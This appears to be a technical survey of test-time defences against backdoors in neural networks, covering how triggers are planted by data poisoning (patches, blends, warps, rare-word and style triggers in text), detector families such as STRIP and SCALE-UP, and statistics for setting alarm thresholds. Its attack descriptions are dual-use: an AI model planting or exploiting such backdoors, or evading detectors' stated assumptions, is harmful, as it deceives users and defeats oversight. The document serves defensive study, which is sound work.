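# Test-time defences against backdoor attacks on neural networks

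## What is a backdoor, and what can still be done after training?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that produces an output chosen by an attacker whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally. A neural network is a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Since nobody writes down the network's rules, a malicious one can't be found by reading the code. Test-time defences, also known as inference-stage defences, are designed for models already in use that may contain a backdoor. They work while the model answers queries, either by flagging inputs that seem to carry a trigger or by making the trigger ineffective.

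### A stop sign with a sticker

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the standard example of a backdoor attack, trained a network to find US traffic signs in photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed limits and warning signs. Acting as the attacker, the researchers pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto training images of stop signs, changed the labels on those copies to "speed limit", and trained the network on the mixture. Adding altered examples like these is called poisoning the training data. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on unaltered images. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the photograph a speed limit with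 95% confidence.

The customer pays someone else to train the network, or downloads a finished one from a public repository. The customer tests it on images kept back for the purpose and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. None of those images has a sticker on it, so the test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

An attacker needs much less than full control of training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor its training data and can only add a few images to the training set. Against a face recognition system with about 600,000 training images, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with only about 50 poisoned images. One of their triggers was a pair of sunglasses.

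Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, give a compact definition. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ a clean input with correct label $y$, and $B$ the trigger function, which turns a clean input into a triggered one. A backdoored classifier satisfies

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(B(x)) = c(y),$$

where $c$ fixes the label that the attacker wants. Usually $c(y)$ is the same label $t$ for every input, and $t$ is the target class ("speed limit" in the example). In the less common all-to-all version each class moves to the next one along, $c(y) = y + 1$.

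No real network meets both equations on every input, so researchers measure how often each one holds. Clean accuracy is the percentage of clean inputs that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the percentage of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. In *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, Xian, Wang and colleagues define the attacker's goal as maximizing the attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy within a small tolerance of that of a model without a backdoor.

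### What a trigger can look like

The yellow square is a patch trigger, which overwrites a small region and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the operation as

$$B(x) = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m,$$

where $p$ is the pattern, $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a sticker, the mask is 1 under the sticker and 0 everywhere else. Give it one small value over the whole picture instead and the result is a blended trigger, a faint second image laid over the first. Chen and colleagues blended in a Hello Kitty cartoon, among other things. They also pointed out that the strength can change between training and use. A faint overlay keeps the poisoned training images inconspicuous, and a stronger one later on makes the attack succeed more often.

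A warping trigger distorts the image instead of adding content to it. In WaNet, the attacker draws random displacements for a coarse grid of points, interpolates them into a smooth field over the whole image, and warps every image with that same field. Human inspectors mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones, compared with at most 8.7% for any of the four older kinds of trigger that Nguyen and Tran also tested.

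All of these apply one fixed change to every input. A sample-specific trigger differs from one input to the next. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, trained a second network to hide the same short string of text in each image as invisible noise that varies with the image. Nguyen and Tran's 2020 attack also varies the trigger by image, and it makes each trigger useless on any other image by training the classifier on correctly labelled images that carry a trigger meant for a different one. In a test with such mismatched triggers, the network classified 88.16% of the images correctly.

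A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from certain classes. For example, the sticker would make the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs but would not affect how it classifies warning signs.

In the stop-sign attack, every poisoned image has a wrong label, which a careful inspector could catch. A clean-label attacker instead puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. "Clean-label" describes only how the attacker plants the backdoor, so the trigger used at test time may still be an ordinary patch.

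In text, a trigger can be a few rare words. In one example from Xian and colleagues, the attacker inserts the meaningless tokens "mn" and "ak" into a short film review. A trigger can also be a writing style. For example, "Manages to be original" becomes "Will have been managing to be original", and the awkward grammar activates the backdoor.

### Why wait until test time?

It is better to deal with a backdoor before test time. Defenders can look for poisoned examples in the training data and remove them, if they have access to it, or scan the finished model. Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to a given class. It repeats this for every class and flags the model if one class needs an abnormally small patch. Defenders can also try to repair the model, for instance by removing neurons that stay inactive on clean images,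 since some of those may serve only the backdoor.

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) note in *IBD-PSC* that such methods usually involve training or retraining a network, which many users of other people's models lack the resources to do. They compare checking inputs, which takes fewer resources, to a firewall.

How many of the earlier options remain depends on how the user got the model. The training data for a downloaded model is normally unavailable, which rules out filtering. The user has the weights, so scanning and repair remain possible in principle, but Hou and colleagues consider a user who has the whole model and a few clean images without the computing resources for repair. Even with those resources, retraining may not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored US sign network on clean Swedish signs, and the backdoor partly survived. The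 resulting classifier had 74.9% accuracy on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

Users of a rented service have even fewer options, because they can only send inputs and receive answers, while almost all repair methods and most scanners need the weights. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, designed their detector for this case. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, that customers who fine-tune a closed model on their own data are hardly better off, since they cannot inspect the resulting model and have to use it as it is. *UFID* extends the same reasoning to image generators offered as a service. Xian and colleagues assume that users may query the model, and perhaps observe its internals, but may not change it, as is the case for some users.

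In all these situations the defender still controls the inputs. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, say the defender can either reject a malicious input or correct it. A detector labels each incoming input clean or triggered and rejects the triggered ones. Correction, or neutralisation, changes the input or the way the model computes its answer so that the trigger loses its effect.

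Detection at this stage is harder than filtering a training set. Someone who filters training data has the clean and poisoned examples together and can look for a group that stands apart. At test time, queries arrive one by one, and the defender has never seen a triggered one. Detection also leaves the backdoor in the model. Guo and colleagues concede that their detector does not reduce the model's underlying vulnerability, so the defence has to run on every query for as long as the model is in service.

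### What the defender has to work with

With the least access, the defender sees only the predicted label, which is enough for the method of Guo and colleagues. Many services also return output probabilities, such as 0.95 for "speed limit" and 0.04 for "stop". These are more informative because they can change even when the label does not. Both levels of access are called black-box.

White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the numbers that the network's neurons produce on the way to an answer. The vector of activations that an input produces at an inner layer is its latent representation. The traffic-sign experiments already gave a reason to look there: Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active when the trigger was in the image and not otherwise. Possession of the weights allows something further, which is to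 run altered copies of the network and compare their answers. (Usage varies. Abad and colleagues reserve "white-box" for defenders who have the training data as well, and would call a defender with only the weights "grey-box".)

Most methods also need a clean validation set, a small collection of trusted inputs used to set up the defence. Xian and colleagues assume 1,000 of them. Guo and colleagues offer one version of their defence that needs no clean inputs and another that uses a few from each class, 100 in their experiments. Someone has to confirm that these inputs are clean, and the set has to resemble the inputs the model will receive in use.

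### How to tell whether a defence works

A detector gives each input a score, with higher scores being more suspicious, and flags the input if its score exceeds a threshold. Suppose five clean inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four triggered inputs score 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three of the four triggered inputs, a true positive rate of 75%. It also flags one of the five clean inputs, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lowers the true positive rate to 50%.

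Since any threshold is a compromise, papers often report a number that does not depend on one. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. The example has 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of one clean and one triggered input. The triggered input with score 0.35 scores higher than three of the clean ones, the next scores higher than four, and the last two score higher than all five. The triggered input therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. In tests by Guo and colleagues, an older detector, STRIP, had an AUROC of 0.989 against a patch but only 0.475, no better than guessing, against a warp.

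A detector with a good AUROC can still be useless in practice. Suppose a service receives 100,000 queries a day, ten of which contain the trigger. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch nine attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The useful figure for deployment is the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, but the false positive rate is hard to predict. *IDEA* (2026), a detector for AI agents that operate a computer screen, targets a false positive rate of 1%. The measured rate across its test data was 0.6% to 0.8%, but it reached 2.3% (7 false alarms in 298) in the worst of the repeated random draws.

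A defence that neutralises backdoors may not raise any alarms to count, so it should be measured by how far it lowers the attack success rate and how much it lowers clean accuracy. Either figure is easy to improve if the other is ignored. For example, scrambling every image beyond recognition will stop most triggers. Yet among the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, about 65% of those at AI conferences reported the attack success rate and only 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the shares were about 80% and 39%.

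Most published results come from small images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of everyday objects in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, has 43 classes and, in the version that Nguyen and Tran used, 39,252 training images of the same size. Backdoors are easy to implant in networks trained on either dataset. The warping attack reached a 99.55% success rate on CIFAR-10 with 94.15% clean accuracy, and a 98.78% success rate on GTSRB with 98.97% clean accuracy.

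Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. When they reran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, all but one either left the attack success rate high or ruined the accuracy on clean images. Most of these defences work on the training process or the model rather than on incoming queries, so this is only indirect evidence about test-time defences. It is still a good reason to check whether anyone has repeated a near-perfect CIFAR-10 score on larger images.

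## What do all the test-time defences have in common?

A detector that blends photographs together and one that measures activations deep inside the network both transform the input, turn the result into a number and compare that number with a threshold. Xian and colleagues formulated this procedure as a statistical test, which makes it possible to work out what the best possible detector would be and what a defender can guarantee about false alarms. Defences that neutralise triggers also transform the input, but they then return the network's prediction for the transformed input instead of deciding whether it contains a trigger.

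### A transformation, a score and a threshold

STRIP, one of the older detectors, blends the query with many clean images, one at a time, and runs the model on each blend. A stop sign blended with a yield sign usually gets a different answer from the same stop sign blended with a no-entry sign. If the stop sign carries the attacker's sticker, the model tends to answer "speed limit" every time. STRIP measures the uncertainty of these answers by their entropy, which is low when the model confidently gives one answer. It flags the query if the entropy is abnormally low.

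In the notation of Xian and colleagues, $T$ is the transformation, $s$ is the score and $\tau$ is the threshold. The detector is

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (alarm)} & \text{if } s(T(x)) \ge \tau,\\ 0 \text{ (no alarm)} & \text{if } s(T(x)) < \tau. \end{cases}$$

For STRIP, $T(x)$ is the list of predictions for the blends, and $s$ is their negative average entropy, so a high score is suspicious. $T$ may depend on the model and the clean validation set. It can be the latent representation that the network computes from $x$, so it need not visibly alter the input.

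The test has two hypotheses. Let $P_{\text{clean}}$ be the distribution of clean inputs and $S$ a random draw from it. Then

$$H_0:\ T(x) \sim T(S), \qquad H_1:\ T(x) \not\sim T(S),$$

where $\sim$ means "has the same distribution as". The null hypothesis $H_0$ is that the query is clean. The alternative is only "not clean", rather than "carries the trigger", because the defender doesn't know what triggered inputs look like.

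An alarm therefore means that the input is unusual, and a clean input can be unusual too, such as a stop sign half covered in snow. *IDEA*, the detector for agents that operate a computer screen, first measures how far the agent's internal state lies from its usual position. It then examines only the steps that lie furthest out, which include nearly all the triggered steps and roughly 5% of the clean ones. It flags about one in seven of these clean steps, so all its false alarms fall on unusual screens.

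The choice of $T$ matters because the defender has to judge a single input, not a whole distribution. Suppose $T(x)$ is the predicted label. Triggered inputs nearly always get the label "speed limit" and clean ones only sometimes do, so the two distributions differ. But the defender learns almost nothing from seeing that label on one input, since plenty of real speed limit signs get it too. A useful $T$ has to map triggered inputs to values that clean inputs rarely produce.

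### Answering the transformed input

A neutralising defence returns

$$\hat y = f(T(x)),$$

where $f$ is the model. Wu and colleagues give this formula for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes computed to fool a model that may have no backdoor at all, but it describes trigger removal equally well. There is no score or threshold. In ShrinkPad, for example, $T$ shrinks the image and pads the border, which moves and resizes any sticker. ZIP degrades the image more heavily and then restores the lost content with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) describes ShrinkPad as a lightweight baseline and ZIP as comparatively expensive to run.

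Some defences change the computation and leave the input as it is. *Kill it with FIRE* works on directions in the network's latent space. Other defences replace the suspect answer. The survey by Wu and colleagues describes Orion, which estimates the original label from the network's early layers, on the grounds that these still carry the input's original features. It also describes NAB, which can get the replacement label from a second model trained on a small clean dataset. REFINE, which *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists among recent methods, transforms the input and remaps the output labels.

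A false alarm from a detector leaves an ordinary user with no answer, or with a delay while somebody checks. A neutralising defence always answers, but the answer may be wrong because the transformation has damaged a clean image. *IDEA* passes each flagged step to a human operator instead of attempting a repair, because a compromised model could repeat the malicious action when asked again.

### The main families

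The table lists the main families of defence. The upper rows are detectors, and the last four neutralise triggers. TeCo applies common image corruptions, such as blur, and compares how robust the prediction is to each kind. SentiNet finds the part of the image that most influenced the prediction and pastes it onto clean images, while Februus cuts out such a region and paints over it. FreqDetector looks for traces of a trigger in an image's frequency components, the fine and coarse wave patterns that add up to the picture. ONION, which works on text, deletes one word at a time and measures the change in perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. *TED++* (2025) follows an input through the layers of the network.

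| Family | What T does | What the defence scores or returns | What it assumes about the trigger | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending (STRIP) | Blends the query with clean images | How little the predictions vary | It still decides the answer in a blended picture | Output probabilities, clean images |
| Amplifying pixels (SCALE-UP) | Multiplies pixel values by increasing factors | Share of copies that keep their label | It survives amplification better than ordinary content | Predicted labels |
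| Corrupting (TeCo) | Applies noise, blur and similar corruptions | How unevenly the prediction survives them | Some corruptions break it much sooner than others | Predicted labels |
| Transplanting (SentiNet) | Pastes the most influential region onto clean images | Share of those images that take the query's label | It is a small patch that works on any image | Weights, clean images |
| Altering the model (IBD-PSC) | Runs the query through copies with amplified weights | Confidence the copies keep in the original label | Its effect survives the changes better than ordinary predictions | Weights, a few clean images |
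| Deleting words (ONION) | Removes one word at a time | Change in perplexity | It is a word that does not fit the text | A separate language model |
| Frequency analysis (FreqDetector) | Computes frequency components | Output of a classifier trained on synthetic triggers | It leaves high-frequency traces | No access to the model |
| Latent distance (Xian and colleagues) | Computes the latent representation | Distance from the average clean input | It moves the input away from clean ones | Activations, clean inputs |
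| Layer tracking (*TED++*) | Computes latent representations at many layers | How far the input strays from the region of clean inputs | It causes an unusual path through the layers | Activations, clean inputs |
| Resizing (ShrinkPad) | Shrinks and pads the image | The answer to the changed image | It depends on its size and position | Predicted labels |
| Repainting (Februus) | Removes a region and fills the gap | The answer to the repainted image | It occupies one region | Weights, an image-filling model |
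| Regenerating (ZIP) | Degrades and restores the image | The answer to the restored image | It does not survive the degradation | Predicted labels, a diffusion model |
| Correcting activations (*Kill it with FIRE*) | Changes the latent representation | The answer computed from the changed representation | It shifts activations in a consistent direction | Weights and activations |

Every defence in the table relies on an assumption, listed in the fourth column, and an attacker who knows the assumption knows what to change. As *TED++* points out, attackers can build backdoors specifically to get around the kind of perturbation that STRIP uses. In a simple enough model, we can calculate exactly how much a detector gains from such an assumption and how much it loses without one.

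### The best possible detector

A detector that flags every input catches every trigger, so defining the best detector requires a limit on the false positive rate. The Neyman–Pearson criterion sets this limit at $\alpha$ and defines the best detector as the one with the highest true positive rate within it.

If the defender knew the distributions of clean and triggered inputs, the solution would be a classical one. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability density of clean inputs and $p_1(x)$ that of triggered inputs. The best detector flags $x$ when the likelihood ratio

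$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

exceeds a constant, which the defender chooses to make the false positive rate equal to $\alpha$. The reason is much like filling a shopping basket on a fixed budget. Where the ratio is 50, each unit of false positive rate that the defender spends buys 50 units of true positive rate. Where it is 2, the same unit buys only 2. The defender should therefore start with the inputs that have the highest ratio and work down until the allowance runs out.

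Real defenders know neither density. To get an explicit rule anyway, Xian and colleagues made three assumptions:

- Clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
- The model is a linear classifier, which answers 1 if $\theta^\top x > 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta$ is its vector of weights.
- The trigger adds a fixed vector $\gamma$ to the input. The defender knows its length $c$ but not its direction.

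The attacker wants triggered inputs to receive label 1. For a triggered input, the quantity $\theta^\top(x+\gamma)$ has a normal distribution with mean $\theta^\top\gamma$ and variance $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$, so the attack succeeds with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\gamma}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Only the numerator depends on the trigger. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\theta^\top\gamma$ is at most $c\lVert\theta\rVert$, and it reaches that value for exactly one vector of length $c$:

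$$\gamma^* = c\,\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

So a defender who has the weights can recover the trigger from them. This is the uniqueness theorem of Xian and colleagues, and it provides the missing density $p_1$.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. It requires the attacker to use the strongest trigger of the given length, but a trigger that points 30 degrees away from $\theta$ still has 87% of the effect on the classifier's output, and in many dimensions there are infinitely many such directions. A linear classifier also cannot learn a separate hidden rule. Pushing an input far enough along $\theta$ changes the answer of any linear classifier, so the attack in the theorem would work without a backdoor. In a deep network, the attacker can train the model to respond to a pattern that has little to do with how it distinguishes the ordinary classes.

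Still, the detection rule that follows is instructive. With the trigger known, clean inputs are centred on 0 and triggered inputs on $\gamma^*$, both with covariance $\Sigma$. Xian and colleagues give the optimal score for an input $z$ as

$$s(z) \propto \exp\!\left(z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - (z-\gamma^*)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\gamma^*)\right).$$

The first term in the exponent is the squared distance of $z$ from the clean centre, and the second is its squared distance from the triggered centre. Both are Mahalanobis distances, which measure each direction relative to how much clean inputs vary in it. (The exact likelihood ratio has a factor of one half in the exponent. Leaving it out does not change which inputs score higher.) When one multiplies out the second term, the quadratic parts cancel and the exponent becomes

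$$2\,\gamma^{*\top}\Sigma^{-1}z - \gamma^{*\top}\Sigma^{-1}\gamma^*.$$

The last part is a constant, so the ideal detector depends on $z$ only through its projection onto $\Sigma^{-1}\gamma^*$. This projection measures how far the input has moved in the trigger's direction.

### What it costs not to know the trigger

For real networks, Xian and colleagues replace this rule with the distance from the clean mean alone, computed from latent representations using a stabilised estimate of the covariance. They call this a proxy for the optimal rule, but it drops the other distance, which contains all the information about the trigger. The distance from the clean mean is the same for an input that moved towards the trigger and one that moved equally far in an irrelevant direction.

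The size of the loss is easy to calculate when $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, meaning that clean inputs vary equally and independently in every direction. For example, the representation could have 512 dimensions, as in the last inner layer of ResNet-18 (a common image classifier), and the trigger could shift it by a length of 5.

A defender who knows the trigger can score each input by projecting it onto the trigger's direction. Clean inputs then have a mean score of 0 and triggered inputs a mean of 5, both with standard deviation 1. The difference between a random triggered score and a random clean one has mean 5 and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(5/\sqrt2) \approx 0.9998$.

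A defender who doesn't know the trigger uses the squared distance from the mean. For a clean input, this is the sum of 512 squared standard normal variables, with mean 512 and standard deviation 32. The trigger raises the mean by $5^2 = 25$, to 537, and the standard deviation to about 33.5. The shift is now smaller than the random variation between clean inputs, and the AUROC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{25}{\sqrt{32^2 + 33.5^2}}\right) \approx 0.71.$$

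The gap is even wider at a useful threshold, such as a false positive rate of 1%, where the defender who knows the trigger catches 99.6% of triggered inputs and the defender who doesn't catches about 6%. For a shift of length $c$ in $d$ dimensions, the AUROC of the distance rule is approximately $\Phi\big(c^2/(2\sqrt{d+c^2})\big)$, so each extra dimension in which the trigger does nothing makes detection harder. With 512 dimensions, an AUROC of 0.99 requires a shift of about 10.8, compared with 3.3 when the defender knows the trigger.

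The distance rule is the best available when nothing is known about the trigger's direction. If every direction is equally likely, averaging the likelihood ratio over all of them gives a function that depends only on the distance from the mean and increases with it. A detector can do better only by relying on an assumption about the trigger, and the fourth column of the table lists these assumptions. STRIP and SCALE-UP don't identify the trigger, but they rely on it behaving in a particular way under a particular disturbance. When it does, they recover some of the lost power.

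Real latent representations don't form spherical clouds, and a backdoor may shift them much more than in this example, but the same weakness appears in practice. *IDEA* tested a distance rule on agents with different triggers, at a target false positive rate of 1%. The rule caught 99.9% of triggered steps when the trigger was a patch in a fixed corner of the screen, but only 53% when the patch appeared at random positions and the agent had to click on it. In the second case, the triggered states stayed close to the clean ones.

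### Setting the threshold with clean inputs only

A defender who has chosen a score still needs a threshold. Since the false positive rate concerns only clean inputs, the defender can control it without ever having seen an attack. Xian and colleagues use a method from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that derives guarantees from the ranks of scores without assuming what their distribution looks like. It has four steps:

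1. Compute the scores of all $n$ clean validation inputs.
2. For any value $\lambda$, let $\hat F(\lambda)$ be the share of these scores that are at most $\lambda$. The same share among all clean inputs that the model could receive, $F(\lambda)$, is unknown.
3. Allow for the difference. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the two functions differ nowhere by more than $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where log is the natural logarithm.
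4. Choose the threshold $\lambda$ for which
$$\hat F(\lambda) = 1-\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With the same probability, $F(\lambda)$ is then at least $1-\alpha$, so at most a fraction $\alpha$ of clean inputs score above the threshold. Here $\delta$ is the risk of drawing an unrepresentative validation set. The theorem assumes that the validation inputs and future clean queries are drawn independently from the same distribution, which may not stay true for long in real-world traffic.

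With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin $\varepsilon$ is about 0.043. A defender who wants a false positive rate of at most 10% must therefore set the threshold at the 943rd lowest clean score, which leaves 57 of the 1,000 scores above it instead of 100. For a limit of 5%, only seven scores may lie above the threshold. For limits below about 4.3%, the formula would require more than 100% of the clean scores to lie at or below the threshold, which is impossible. Xian and colleagues then use the highest clean score as the threshold, and their theorem no longer applies. To have the theorem cover a limit of 1%, the defender would need about 18,400 clean inputs, which is a lot for someone who downloaded a model because they had little data.

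They report that the measured false positive rates match the bound for all ten image attacks they tested. But the plots run from 0 to 1, so it is hard to see how close the match is at the low rates that matter in deployment.

### Fewer clean inputs are enough

The limit of 4.3% comes from the inequality and isn't inherent in the problem. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) calculate the probabilities exactly in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. Suppose the threshold is the highest of $n$ clean scores. The true false positive rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if none of the $n$ validation inputs falls in the most suspicious fraction $\alpha$ of clean inputs, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. For $\alpha = 0.01$, this falls below 0.05 once $n$ reaches 299. So 299 clean inputs are enough for a guarantee that requires 18,400 under the other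 bound.

With more inputs, the defender can afford a lower threshold. If it is the $k$-th score from the bottom, the probability of exceeding $\alpha$ is at most

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{n-j},$$

and Tong and colleagues choose the smallest $k$ that brings this below $\delta$. With 1,000 inputs, a limit of 1% and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the fifth-highest score. By the same calculation, the fallback of Xian and colleagues is safer than their theorem suggests. The highest of 1,000 scores keeps the false positive rate below about 0.3% with 95% probability.

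An overcautious threshold lets more triggered inputs through. For a limit of 5%, the exact method allows 38 of the 1,000 clean scores above the threshold, while the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound allows only 7. In the 512-dimensional example, the distance detector would catch about 16% of triggered inputs with the exact threshold and about 5% with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz threshold.

In return, the looser bound holds for every threshold at once, so the defender can change $\alpha$ after seeing the results, whereas the exact method fixes $\alpha$ in advance. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, offer a compromise that covers all thresholds but is most precise at small false positive rates. They criticise the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz correction as extremely conservative at these rates, where a detector has to operate, because it adds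 the same amount at every threshold.

### A guarantee that holds only on average

Ordinary conformal methods make a weaker promise. They give each query a p-value, which is roughly the share of clean inputs that look at least as suspicious:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the validation scores and $\#$ counts them. The detector raises an alarm if $p(x) \le \alpha$. A clean query is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$.

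That probability averages over all the validation sets the defender might have drawn, but a particular defender keeps using one set. The true false positive rate for that set can be higher or lower than $\alpha$. Bates and colleagues restate an earlier result that the exact distribution of this rate across sets is a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 1,000 clean inputs and a target of 1%, the average rate is 1%, but about 46% of defenders end up above 1% and about 7% above 1.5%. Tong and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation with 1,000 datasets. They set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the clean examples in each dataset exceeded it, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%.

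*IDEA* uses the average guarantee and states that it does not hold for each draw. It sets the final threshold from 246 to 359 clean steps, depending on the draw. With 300 clean inputs and a target of 1%, the Beta distribution implies that about 6% of defenders will have a true rate above 2%, so the 2.3% that *IDEA* measured in its worst draw is not very surprising. *RPP* (2026) also calibrates on clean validation data, but it flags the lowest scores, because its score measures stability under noise and tends to be unusually small for poisoned inputs.

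### What the guarantee leaves out

The threshold theorem gives no guarantee about how many triggered inputs a detector catches. A detector that scored every input with a random number between 0 and 1 would satisfy the theorem, with a false positive rate of at most 5% and an equally low true positive rate. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove anything about the true positive rate without assumptions about triggered inputs. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that no detector can work universally without taking the adversary into account, except in very small cases.

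*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), a detector for models that learn from image-text pairs, reverses the test. It takes "poisoned" as the null hypothesis and limits the share of poisoned pairs that pass as clean. The mathematics is the same, but the reference set must now consist of poisoned pairs that resemble future ones, which a coarse first stage collects. Someone who has just downloaded a model and has never seen its trigger has no such pairs.

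The theorem also assumes that scores vary continuously, which is often untrue of detectors that use only labels. A score such as "the share of altered copies that keep their label" can take only a few values. If 3% of clean inputs get the highest value, the only threshold that keeps the false positive rate at or below 1% is one that never raises an alarm. This happened when *IDEA* adapted SCALE-UP to screen-operating agents. SCALE-UP's scores tied at the threshold, and it never flagged anything.

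A less obvious problem arises when the defender uses the same clean inputs to fit the score and to set the threshold. Computing a distance from the clean mean requires estimates of the mean and covariance, which fit the inputs used to compute them more closely than new inputs. For example, if the covariance is estimated in the usual way from 1,000 normally distributed inputs in 512 dimensions, the squared distances of those inputs average about 512, but the squared distance of a new clean input averages about 1,050. A threshold based on the original inputs would flag practically every new clean query. The problem is extreme in *IDEA*, whose states have 2,048 dimensions, more than the number of clean steps in the fitting set, so every step in that set has exactly the same distance.

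The theorem rules this out by requiring that the scores behave like independent draws from one distribution, but Xian and colleagues' algorithm uses the full validation set both to fit its score and to set the threshold. They were aware of the danger, so to choose how strongly to stabilise the covariance estimate, they split the validation set, fitted the score on the larger part and checked that both parts had similar scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of numbers. Passing this test means only that it found no clear difference, which is weaker than what the theorem requires.

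The standard remedy is to fit the score on one part of the clean data and set the threshold on the rest, as Tong and colleagues, Bates and colleagues and *IDEA* do. A defender who splits 1,000 clean inputs in half has 500 for setting the threshold, more than the 299 required for a rate of 1%. But the 500 left for fitting the score are fewer than the 512 dimensions of the representation, so the ordinary covariance matrix has no inverse and the defender needs a stabilised estimate to compute a distance.

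## Can a trigger be spotted by disturbing the input and watching the answer?

If an image contains a trigger, the model's answer should stay the same when a defender changes the rest of the image. The label of an ordinary stop sign depends on the red octagon and the lettering, so it changes once enough of them is covered or altered. The defender can check whether the answer changes without knowing what the trigger looks like.

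Some detectors disturb the query by mixing it with other images, others brighten or blur it, and one alters the model instead. The choice matters because a trigger that withstands one disturbance may fail under another.

### Blending the query with other pictures

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, score a query by the model's average entropy over $N$ blends with randomly chosen clean images. Let $y_{n,i}$ be the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for the $n$-th blend. With $M$ classes, the average entropy is

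$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i},$$

and the detector flags the query if $H(x)$ is at or below a threshold. Most of the experiments used 100 blends, which means 100 extra queries per input.

Suppose a model with ten classes gives the attacker's class 98% on a blend and divides the remaining 2% equally among the other nine. The entropy of that prediction is

$$-0.98\log_2 0.98 - 0.02\log_2\frac{0.02}{9} \approx 0.20 \text{ bits}.$$

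If the model gives every class 10% instead, the entropy is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits.

Whether 0.2 bits is suspicious depends on the model. On one of the CIFAR-10 models that Gao and colleagues tested, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 bits, and the threshold for a 1% false positive rate was 0.28. On a model for MNIST digits, the clean average was only 0.196 bits, and the threshold was 0.026. They set these thresholds by fitting a normal distribution to the entropies of clean images and using its lower tail. The fit is poor far out in the tail. For a false positive rate of 0.05% on MNIST, it gives a negative threshold, but entropy can't be negative. Thresholds based on the ranks of clean scores don't have this problem.

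The main experiments covered five combinations of dataset and trigger, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. With the false positive rate preset to 1%, STRIP missed no triggered images in four of the combinations and 1.85% in the other, a small square on MNIST. (Gao and colleagues write that it always missed fewer than 1% at this setting, but their own table contradicts this.) STRIP separated clean and triggered images perfectly even when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty covering the whole picture. On GTSRB, ten blends were enough, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

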